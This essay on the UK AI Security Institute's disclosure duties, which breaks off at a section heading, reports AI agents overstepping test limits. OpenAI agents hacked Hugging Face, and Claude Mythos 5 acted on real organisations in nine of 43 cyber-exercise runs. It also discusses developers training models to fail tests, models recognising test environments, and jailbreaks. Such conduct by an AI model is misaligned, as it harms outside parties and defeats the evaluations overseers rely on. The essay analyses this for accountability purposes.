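# What governments must disclose about publicly funded AI safety research, and what they may keep secret

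## What do governments pay for, and who could expect a report on it?

Governments have begun to employ scientists to test advanced AI models and study the harm they could do. An AI safety body is a government institute or office that does this work. The UK founded the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Taxpayers fund the research, but much of it concerns unreleased commercial products, or subjects such as hacking and biological weapons, where a full report could itself do harm. A reporting duty is a public body's obligation to account for its work or findings to ministers, a legislature or the public. These duties differ between countries and, within one country, between kinds of work. This section starts with the British body because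 it is the oldest.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Peter Kyle wrote as technology secretary in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud.

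The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems, for two reasons. The first is that developers test their own models to no common standard, and nobody outside can verify the results. The second is that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. The first is a reason to let outsiders see the results of government tests, but they cannot see everything when a test draws on secret knowledge.

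Under the same paper, AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. In a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan (2025) described its testing as a voluntary collaboration with developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

It does have money. On its website the AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement he made to Parliament as minister for AI, counted more than 100 technical specialists on the staff. An additional £120 million followed in 

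HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave the funding as a single sum, not a yearly rate. The sum equals nearly two years of the existing budget.

Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government then broke up. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specified that AISI would sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that houses No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions. At the end of November, the page on AISI's website carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still listed AISI as part of DSIT.

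AISI is part of a government department, not a separate legal body, so the department's ministers and most senior official answer for it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office as a witness alongside AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, whom MPs questioned in October 2026. The House of Commons had appointed that committee to examine the business department, not the Cabinet Office.

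### What the money buys

AISI is best known for testing proprietary models, above all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A developer gives AISI's staff access to a model, often before release (a pre-deployment evaluation) and usually under a voluntary access agreement with confidentiality terms. *Our First Year*, written by Ilott and Leung when they were AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes three methods. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model through detailed scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure how much it helped them. Ilott and Leung added that AISI could not publish all its results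 because they often contain sensitive material. The developer and the government can expect to be told what a test found, but the public has a much weaker claim to that information.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also does its own research, on questions that its researchers choose and sometimes on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its home page features a study in the journal *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, and a comparison of hacking ability in which recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The audience for this work is other researchers, and publication is the usual way to reach them.

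Grants pay for research by people outside government. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute invited academics, companies and civil society groups to apply for up to £200,000 each, and it now says its grant funding totals more than £15 million. The grant holder normally writes up the results.

Advice to ministers is the work that outsiders are least likely to see. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and said he would publish it that afternoon, according to a transcript posted online by the MP Liam Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He did so, but if he had kept the letter private, few people would have known to ask for it.

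### Four kinds of obligation

People who say that a public body "must report" can mean four quite different things.

The firmest reporting duty is one that Parliament writes into an Act, setting out what a body must report and how often. For example, the Climate Change Act 2008 requires the Climate Change Committee to lay a progress report before Parliament every year. AISI has no Act of its own. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, but Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, found that ministers had still not introduced the law they had promised on the most powerful models.

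Every department is accountable for its spending. It publishes yearly accounts, the National Audit Office audits them, and MPs can question the permanent secretary about value for money. One example is DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025–26, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite for the dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI identified through pre-deployment evaluations. Readers of such a report learn roughly what the money achieved, but the department does not have to include the result of any particular test.

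Under release on request, officials provide information only when someone asks for it. A journalist might ask the Cabinet Office for the dates of all AISI's tests in 2026. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, that is a freedom of information (FOI) request, and officials must supply the dates unless an exemption, a legal ground for refusal, applies. For many exemptions, they must also carry out a public interest test, weighing the case for disclosure against the case for maintaining the exemption. In practice, it is hard to ask for a record without knowing that it exists.

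Finally, a body can promise to publish, in a policy or a contract. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT promised that AISI would "appropriately share its findings" with a list of recipients that included the public. The word "appropriately" lets AISI decide what to share, and ministers can drop a policy without asking Parliament. A promise in a contract is more binding, but members of the public generally can't enforce it because they aren't parties to the contract.

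### What companies owe the government is a separate matter

All four obligations fall on a public body, but much of the current argument in Westminster is about what AI companies must disclose to the government. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of statutory powers to obtain access to models.

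Closing those gaps would give the government more information, but not necessarily the public. Without a further rule, AISI could keep even a company's complete report secret. A strict duty on AISI to publish would cover only the information it has, and under a voluntary system companies have a large say in what that is.

### The six parts of a finding

A finding from an AISI test has at least six parts, and officials can publish or withhold each one separately. Suppose a company called Larkfield lets AISI test its model Tern 2 three weeks before release.

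| Part of the finding | The invented test |
|---|---|
| That a test took place | AISI ran a pre-deployment evaluation in March. |
| Which model AISI tested | Tern 2, by Larkfield. |
| The headline result | Tern 2 completed 26 of 40 hacking tasks; the best earlier model completed 15. Testers also got past its safeguards. |
| The method | Each task ran on a simulated company network, with ten attempts allowed. Four specialists spent 60 hours attacking the safeguards. |
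| The exact weaknesses | Two sequences of prompts, word for word, that made Tern 2 help with an attack it should have refused. |
| What the developer changed | Larkfield retrained a filter to stop one sequence and began monitoring accounts for the other. |

Ministers already divide findings in this way. In an answer of October 2025, Narayan said that AISI had tested over 30 models, which disclosed little more than that tests took place. In June 2026 a minister went further in the House of Lords and named two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The minister said that AISI had access to both before release and that the government used this access to identify risks in advance, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not say in that statement what the risks were. The "dozens of vulnerabilities" in DSIT's annual report are a headline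 result of a sort, but the figure is a total across models, so readers can't tell how many each company's product had.

Some of the parts depend on each other. If AISI disclosed only that it had tested an unreleased model in March, and Larkfield were the only large developer to release one in April, most observers would guess the name. A score of 26 out of 40 means little to readers who do not know how hard the tasks were, so without the method they would have to take the result on trust. A detailed account of Larkfield's new filter might help an attacker find the weakness it was meant to cover, especially if other companies' models shared that weakness. AISI can record what its own staff did and saw, but it may know about Larkfield's changes only because Larkfield chose to report them.

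## Why do governments withhold findings, and how well does each reason hold up?

In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI aims to publish results where it can. He was declining to disclose that a test took place and which model AISI tested, which are the two least revealing parts of a finding. Five months later another minister disclosed both facts about two Anthropic models to the House of Lords. The sensitivities evidently depend on the model and the date, and outsiders cannot judge whether they apply from a phrase as broad as "commercial and security sensitivities". That phrase combines several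 claims about harm, which cover different parts of a finding and are not equally strong.

### Commercial confidentiality

A developer that lends out an unreleased model takes a commercial risk. For example, AISI tested Tern 2, a model from the invented company Larkfield, in March. If AISI had announced the test at the time, rivals would have known that a launch was near. They would have learned from the score how far behind they were, and they might have learned from a description of the new filter how Larkfield builds its safeguards. Before release, this risk can be a reason to withhold all six parts of a finding.

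Commercial confidentiality covers much less after Tern 2 is released. Anyone with an account can then give the model a series of hacking tasks and count the successes, so hiding AISI's score protects little. Only facts that customers can't discover keep their commercial value, such as how the model behaves with its safeguards switched off, or what Larkfield's engineers told AISI about its training.

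The UK AI Security Institute guards such facts closely. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes staff working in groups with named lists of members, where each group sees only the information it needs. Every main AI company and every pre-deployment exercise has a code name.

Ministers can argue that AISI has access to these models only because developers allow it, and that developers might withdraw access if AISI published too freely. This is a better argument than a company's wish for privacy, which would not by itself justify much secrecy in a taxpayer-funded body.

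### How voluntary access works

The practice began at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that agreed to let government agencies test their next models before and after release. Ten countries and the European Union joined the arrangement, which had no legal backing.

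*Early lessons* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants a test to run. Staff write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model, because the launch may be only weeks away. They run automated tests first and produce a checked report within one or two weeks. If those results are worrying, staff attack the safeguards by hand, and in the most serious cases they bring in expert red-teamers or run human uplift studies, which can take several more weeks. AISI then reports to the developer, ideally in time for changes before release. To do this well, it wants a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best, but the developer can refuse any of these requests.

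In return, the developer gets free work from specialists, some of whom can draw on national security knowledge that no company can buy. Narayan told Parliament that working with AISI had led OpenAI and Anthropic to each deal with dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

### What the published agreements contain

The government has signed a memorandum of understanding (a written statement of what two parties intend) with each of three developers. Narayan said in the same answer that the full details were on the government's website.

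The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has a single sentence on AISI, under which the two sides will continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce those risks. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists a new programme for sharing technical information among the things that the partnership with AISI "may include". The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes furthest, as the company is to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models.

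| Term | Anthropic (February 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | No specific term | No specific term | "Priority technical access" |
| Confidentiality of test results | None | None | None; shared data must comply with privacy law |
| Company's right to review a report | None | None | None |
| AISI's right to publish | None | None | None |
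| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so separate contracts could cover everything these three texts leave out. The government has published no such contract, so outsiders can't see the terms that would matter most to them: how long AISI must keep a result confidential, whether the company may read a draft or strike out passages, and whether AISI may publish over the company's objection.

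Google DeepMind also has a research memorandum with AISI. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) summarises it without reproducing the text, and mentions shared access to proprietary models and data, and joint reports and publications. Joint papers on topics such as how to monitor a model's reasoning are welcome, but a company can publish them with AISI for years without AISI ever publishing an assessment of the company's products.

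The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, provides one clue to the missing terms. Its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that, for one developer whose model AISI tested that September, evaluators may publish independently after the company reviews and possibly redacts their work. If the entry is right, that developer sees drafts and may be able to remove passages, although neither right appears in any of the three memoranda.

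### What a developer stands to gain and lose

A calculation with invented figures shows why officials worry about access. Suppose AISI's testing is worth £2 million to Larkfield, because it provides specialists' time and finds flaws that Larkfield can fix before customers or criminals discover them. There is a 40% chance that AISI finds something damaging, and if AISI publishes that finding under Tern 2's name, Larkfield loses £10 million in sales and reputation.

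Larkfield gains by giving access when V is greater than p × q × L, where V is the value of the testing, p is the chance of a damaging finding, q is the share of such findings that AISI publishes, and L is the loss from each publication. With V = 2, p = 0.4 and L = 10, the break-even point is q = 2 ÷ (0.4 × 10) = 0.5. If AISI publishes more than half of its damaging findings, Larkfield does better to refuse access.

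| AISI's practice | Expected cost of publication | Result if Larkfield gives access | Result if it refuses | Larkfield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every damaging finding | 0.4 × £10m = £4m | −£2m | £0 | Refuse |
| Publish a quarter of them | 0.4 × 0.25 × £10m = £1m | +£1m | £0 | Give access |
| Publish every one after a fix, which cuts the loss to £3m | 0.4 × £3m = £1.2m | +£0.8m | £0 | Give access |
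| Publish every one, under a law that makes refusal cost £30m | 0.4 × £10m = £4m | −£2m | −£30m | Give access |

AISI can keep Larkfield's cooperation by publishing less or by publishing later. It could also make refusing access more expensive. Suppose AISI published a list of every model it had tested before release, and customers who noticed that Tern 2 was missing took £3 million of business elsewhere. Refusing would then cost Larkfield more than the £2 million it would lose by giving access, even if AISI published everything. Because Narayan refused in January to say which companies had given access, companies did not face that pressure.

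Under compulsory access, the route the European Union has taken in its AI Act, a company can't deny a testing body access because it publishes its findings. Larkfield would still expect to lose £2 million, though, so it would have an incentive to do the minimum. It could send the model late and keep its best engineers out of meetings, since the law can't ensure candour. Suppose this halved AISI's chance of finding a damaging flaw, from 40% to 20%. If AISI published every such finding, the public would learn of a damaging flaw in one test out of five, compared with one in ten under the voluntary arrangement where AISI publishes a quarter. But the government would learn of half as many flaws as it does under that arrangement.

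A recent case suggests that at least one developer will tolerate a good deal of disclosure. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's usual cyber safeguards were off and AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own analysis alongside a second, independent report from AISI. Between those dates, Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from AISI, reportedly because of pressure from Washington rather than because of the disclosure.

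The fear of losing access is reasonable, but it supports less secrecy than ministers tend to claim. It justifies letting the developer see a finding first and fix the flaw, but once the model is on sale, it is a poor reason to hide that a test took place.

### Hazardous detail

Some findings are dangerous to publish because they could help someone cause harm. The two sequences of prompts that defeated Tern 2's safeguards would let a reader repeat the attack the same day. Tests of biological knowledge can be more dangerous, because a realistic task may have to describe how to make a weapon. AISI notes in *Early lessons* that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about how harm could be done and who might do it. At the time, AISI was still working out how to share results that touched on national security, even with the developer.

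This is the best reason for secrecy, but also one of the narrowest. It justifies withholding the exact weaknesses, some of the method and occasionally the developer's changes, but seldom the main result. For example, the business publication Raconteur reported that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. That finding doesn't show readers how to perform one. An exception would be an announcement by AISI that only Tern 2 could guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, because criminals would then know which product to buy.

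Security researchers have long dealt with a similar problem in ordinary software by telling the maker about a flaw and publishing it once a fix is available. That practice does not fully suit AI models. A prompt that no longer works on Tern 2 may still work on a rival's model, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even so, a delay with a fixed end is easier to defend than indefinite silence, because once it expired, officials would have to explain why the danger remained.

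AISI's silence also hinders attackers who can't do the research themselves more than those who can. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, who told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. A state that had stolen Tern 2 could search it for weaknesses for as long as it liked.

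### Tests that a model could learn

A test stops measuring ability once a model has been trained on the answers. Tern 2 completed 26 of AISI's 40 hacking tasks, and the best earlier model completed 15. If the earlier model's developer had trained it on the solutions to 20 of the tasks, it would have completed those 20 and perhaps seven or eight of the rest, and would have appeared better at hacking than Tern 2. A developer worried about regulation might instead train a model to fail. AISI lists this among the problems it expects.

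AISI keeps part of its method secret to prevent gaming, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. One of AISI's critics, the Ada Lovelace Institute, offers good support for this policy. The institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, complains in *Safety first?* (2024) that existing tests are easy to manipulate by training models on the evaluation dataset.

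The argument justifies keeping live test tasks secret, but not withholding the results. AISI could still publish how many attempts a model had, which tools it could use, how human experts scored on the same tasks, and a few examples it no longer uses. It has already released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, for anyone to use. Outsiders would still have no way to check that the live tasks are any good.

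The developer, not the public, is the main threat, because it has the strongest motive to cheat and the easiest opportunity. Unless it agrees otherwise, its computers can record AISI's test prompts as they pass through, which is why AISI asks for what it calls non-logging guarantees. Refusing to publish does nothing to stop a developer from recording the prompts.

A newer concern is that publishing details of the test environment, and not only the questions, could make a test less reliable. According to the Future of Life Institute, AISI's testing of a model in September 2025 included evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a full description of a simulated company network could end up in that text and help a later model recognise a similar one. AISI would then have a reason to limit what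 it publishes about the environment, at least until it had built a new one.

### Relations with allies

Intelligence services share secrets on condition that the recipient gets permission before passing them on. AISI's foreign partnerships create a milder version of this obligation. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the two countries' institutes would share information and exchange staff. A later technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, commits the two governments to advancing AISI's partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST. Australia joined in May 2026, and the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) includes sharing information on emerging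 capabilities and risks.

If AISI published something that CAISI had told it in confidence, CAISI might stop sharing information with it. This risk could justify withholding any of the six parts, but only where the information came from the ally. AISI's own measurement of an American company's model belongs to AISI, subject to whatever it has promised the company.

In practice the larger risk has been that an ally would cut off access to the models themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Early in September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations but not to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as a break with the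 company's practice. On 22 September, the day Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that month that Anthropic had declined to submit.

Politico published the explanation on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and justified the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies".

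On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most restricted model, since at least 9 September, a gap of more than a month.

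The US official's stated objection was to the order in which governments saw the models. Nobody quoted in these reports complained that AISI had published too much, and its discretion had not protected it. The episode therefore does not prove that AISI must be discreet to keep Washington's trust. It could still make officials more cautious, since they now know how quickly access can disappear and may hesitate to embarrass an American company. There is no sign of that so far, as AISI and Anthropic published their reports on Mythos 5 twelve days after the Telegraph's story.

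The interruption also weakens the case for secrecy about which models AISI has seen. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. Parliament and the public needed to know that, and the admission does not appear to have harmed any ally.

### Frank advice

Governments of all parties argue that they need to discuss policy in private. Officials who expect newspapers to publish what they write may write more carefully, or phone instead. Ministers may also want to consider an unpopular option without having to defend it before they have decided. Freedom of information law includes an exemption on these grounds.

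None of the six parts of a finding is advice. Tern 2's score is a fact, even if it is quoted in a paper advising ministers to ask Larkfield to postpone its launch. But a department can put findings and advice in one document and then treat the whole document as confidential. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office makes this more likely, because its scientists now work in the part of government whose main job is to advise the Prime Minister. Officials can avoid this by recording results separately from recommendations.

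The letter from AISI's directors that Burnham published in November 2026 is a small test of the argument. Publishing it gave Parliament something definite to debate and did not obviously harm the government. However, the directors may have written it with publication in mind, and publishing a letter about which company to trust might have been more harmful. Once ministers have made and announced a decision, they also have less reason to hide the evidence they had when making it.

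### The case for openness

The most basic argument for disclosure is that taxpayers should be able to find out what they get for their money. The government's figure of dozens of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret, because it could mean dozens of trivial flaws or a few that would have caused disasters among many that would not. It would help to know how severe each flaw was and whether the developer had already found it, which AISI could disclose without publishing any prompts. An auditor could also examine the evidence in private and report a conclusion, so value for money is a stronger argument for independent scrutiny than for full publication.

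Replication requires more disclosure. Scientists trust a result more when others have obtained it independently, and AI testing is new enough to need that check. AISI thinks the science is too immature to certify a system as safe. Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of common standards between AISI and CAISI. To repeat a test, outsiders need the method and a model to run it on, and even after a model is released, they usually can't get the version without safeguards. Replication is also where openness conflicts most directly with keeping tests secret from future models.

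The publications on Mythos 5 partly substitute for replication. Anthropic's researchers examined the transcripts of all nine runs in which the model had misbehaved, and readers can compare their account with AISI's. Nobody ran the exercise again, but the two organisations had different interests in what the transcripts showed. AISI also risked embarrassment, because its decision to leave the internet connected had made the incident possible. None of the five reasons for secrecy justifies withholding findings to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can seldom tell when that is the real motive.

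Openness also guards against capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to examine. The British government also works with the firms it examines. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported AISI's change of name and the government's memorandum with Anthropic as news of the same day. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and OpenAI has worked with the Ministry of Justice. The AI Security Institute advertises on its website its "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which it could lose by offending them. People also move between government and the companies. In September 2026 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, to take a global lobbying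 role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency.

None of this shows that AISI has softened a result, and its reports on Mythos 5 are evidence that it will publish unwelcome ones. But if most results stay secret, outsiders can't easily tell an honest testing body from a captured one.

In May 2024, when AISI was six months old, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had asked for, and that AISI could usually only send prompts to the models it did receive. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that current evaluation practices suited companies better than the public, and asked Parliament for powers to compel access to models and training data and to block unsafe releases.

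Access has improved greatly since then. AISI has tested dozens of models, including Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. The law has not changed, although the government renewed its promise of legislation in a parliamentary answer in January 2025 (UK Parliament, 2025). When an MP suggested in May 2026 that voluntary commitments were not enough, Narayan began his reply by pointing to existing regulations. The loss of access that September was the kind of failure the Ada Lovelace Institute had predicted, although it had expected companies to cause it. A British statute might not have helped against a request from the White House. By August 2025 the institute was also asking who should decide what "safe AI" means, one of five tests for a future bill described in MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

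Responding to AISI's change of name in February 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the New York research institute AI Now, warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems before they were ready. She was concerned mainly with military uses of AI, and said that evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships". The government has since signed memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so evaluation is less insulated now than when she wrote. The Mythos 5 reports are evidence that AISI's scrutiny was not superficial in one case, but they concern a hacking exercise and do not describe how AISI examines systems for the armed forces.

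Finally, people who buy and use AI models could make better decisions with the results. Raconteur found that AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside results for 22 that it left anonymous. A bank can learn from the anonymous results that it should not rely on any vendor's safeguards, but it can't tell which vendor's are weakest. AISI can fairly object that customers might mistake a good score for an endorsement, and that the score may not even describe the product on sale, because AISI often tests an early version that the developer later changes. It could meet much of that objection by naming the version and the date of the test. The government depends less on publication than other buyers do. When DSIT chose Anthropic for the GOV.UK assistant, AISI was part of the same department, whereas a hospital or a small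 business has only what AISI publishes.

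## What must the AI Security Institute tell Parliament, and what happens when MPs ask for more?

Parliament is the main body that can question AISI on behalf of taxpayers. MPs approve its funding, the ministers responsible for it answer to them, and their committees can call its officials to give evidence. But individual MPs have no right to read its test reports, and the answers they have received have depended largely on what ministers wanted to disclose at the time.

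### What the law requires

No Act of Parliament appears to oblige AISI to publish its findings. AISI has no founding Act that could contain such a duty. Of the general laws that bind it as part of a government department, one requires the department to account for its money, and another, the Freedom of Information Act, applies only when someone makes a request. If AISI tested Tern 2, the invented model from Larkfield, and kept all six parts of the finding to itself, it would break neither law as long as nobody asked for them.

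AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report summarises results from many models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the government published the report to strengthen transparency, improve public understanding and shape the debate about AI. These are policy reasons, and a later government that did not find them persuasive could stop publishing without changing any law.

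Ministers do have a duty to Parliament, but a weaker one. Both Houses resolved in 1997 that ministers must give Parliament accurate information and be as open as possible, refusing only when disclosure would not be in the public interest. The Ministerial Code, the Prime Minister's rules for ministers, repeats this. Under the Code, a minister who knowingly misled MPs about a test of Tern 2 should offer to resign, but one who refused to discuss the test would be within the rules if he thought the public interest required it. He makes that judgement himself, and MPs who disagree can't challenge it in court.

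### What the accounts disclose

The firmest duty is to account for spending. Under the Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000, a department prepares accounts each year and sends them to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the head of the National Audit Office, who checks that they give a true and fair view and that the department spent its money on what Parliament intended. The accounts then go to the House of Commons under section 6(4) of the Act.

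DSIT (2026) published its annual report and accounts for 2025–26 on 14 July, eight days before the fact sheet that announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. The overview has two passages on AISI. In the first, Emran Mian, then DSIT's permanent secretary, called AISI the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. He reported that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, published its first Trends Report, "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers" and grown to over 100 technical staff. He also praised Inspect, its testing software. The second passage is two sentences long and adds only that the department is still expanding the country's ability to measure and deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

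Neither passage names a model or gives a test result. Mian confirmed that access agreements exist, but did not say which companies had signed them, what the terms were, or how often AISI had asked for a model and failed to get it.

Parliament can learn little about AISI's work from DSIT's performance measures either. The department placed AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust", and the only key indicator listed for that outcome is the percentage of adults who report potentially harmful content or behaviour online in a four-week period. AISI's success or failure in finding serious flaws in frontier models would hardly change that figure. DSIT also listed ten principal risks at the end of the year, ranging from the failure of a research university to outages of public websites. The list did not include the loss of access to frontier models, which happened less than six months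 later.

AISI's small size is another reason accounts are a poor guide to it. DSIT was responsible for £58.5 billion of research and development investment over four years, or about £14.6 billion a year. AISI's £66 million is less than half of one per cent of that annual figure. Dividing the £66 million by the 30 models tested would not give the cost of a test, because the £66 million is one year's budget, the count of models goes back to 2023, and the money also pays for AISI's own research.

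The National Audit Office could find out much more if it chose to. The National Audit Act 1983 allows it to examine whether a department has used its resources economically, efficiently and effectively, and gives it access to the documents it reasonably needs. Its auditors could read the records behind the "dozens of vulnerabilities" that DSIT reported and check how many were serious. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, could then question DSIT's permanent secretary about the findings. The Act does not allow the auditors to question the merits of a policy, so they could criticise AISI for wasting money on a test, but not ministers for making tests voluntary. MPs can suggest a subject to the auditors but can't order them to examine it.

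### What select committees can demand

Select committees are small cross-party groups of MPs, most of which follow one department. Standing Order No. 152 of the House of Commons lets the departmental committees send for "persons, papers and records". Some committees also include members of the House of Lords. One of these is the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out its power to require documents and examine witnesses across departments.

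A committee's powers to summon witnesses and demand papers are weaker against the government than against private citizens and companies. A committee can't formally order a minister to attend, because ministers are members of one House or the other. It also can't force a government department to hand over papers without a vote of the whole House.

Officials who appear before parliamentary committees speak for their ministers. Under the government's guidance, known as the Osmotherly Rules, ministers normally agree when a committee asks for a particular official. Officials are expected to follow ministers' instructions on what to disclose, and they can withhold information on grounds such as national security and commercial confidentiality. Parliament has never approved these rules, but civil servants follow them.

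Suppose a committee asked AISI's director for the full report on Tern 2. He would consult his minister, who might refuse on commercial grounds. The committee could complain in public, question the minister, or ask to read the report in private. If all that failed, an MP could propose a motion ordering the government to produce the report. A government with a majority, which Labour has had since 2024, would normally defeat the motion.

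Such motions sometimes succeed. In November 2017, when the government had no majority of its own, the Commons passed one requiring ministers to give a select committee their studies of how Brexit would affect different industries. Ministers still kept some control over what MPs saw. They supplied about 850 pages but left out material they considered commercially sensitive or damaging to the negotiations. The committee later published most of what it received.

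AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has also made it less clear which committee should question it. Liam Byrne's committee scrutinises the business department. It can reasonably question Narayan, the minister for AI, who holds a post in both departments, but the official who answers for AISI's spending is in the Cabinet Office, which another committee scrutinises. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September 2026 that ministers had not yet decided where some parts of DSIT would go.

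### The request of May 2024

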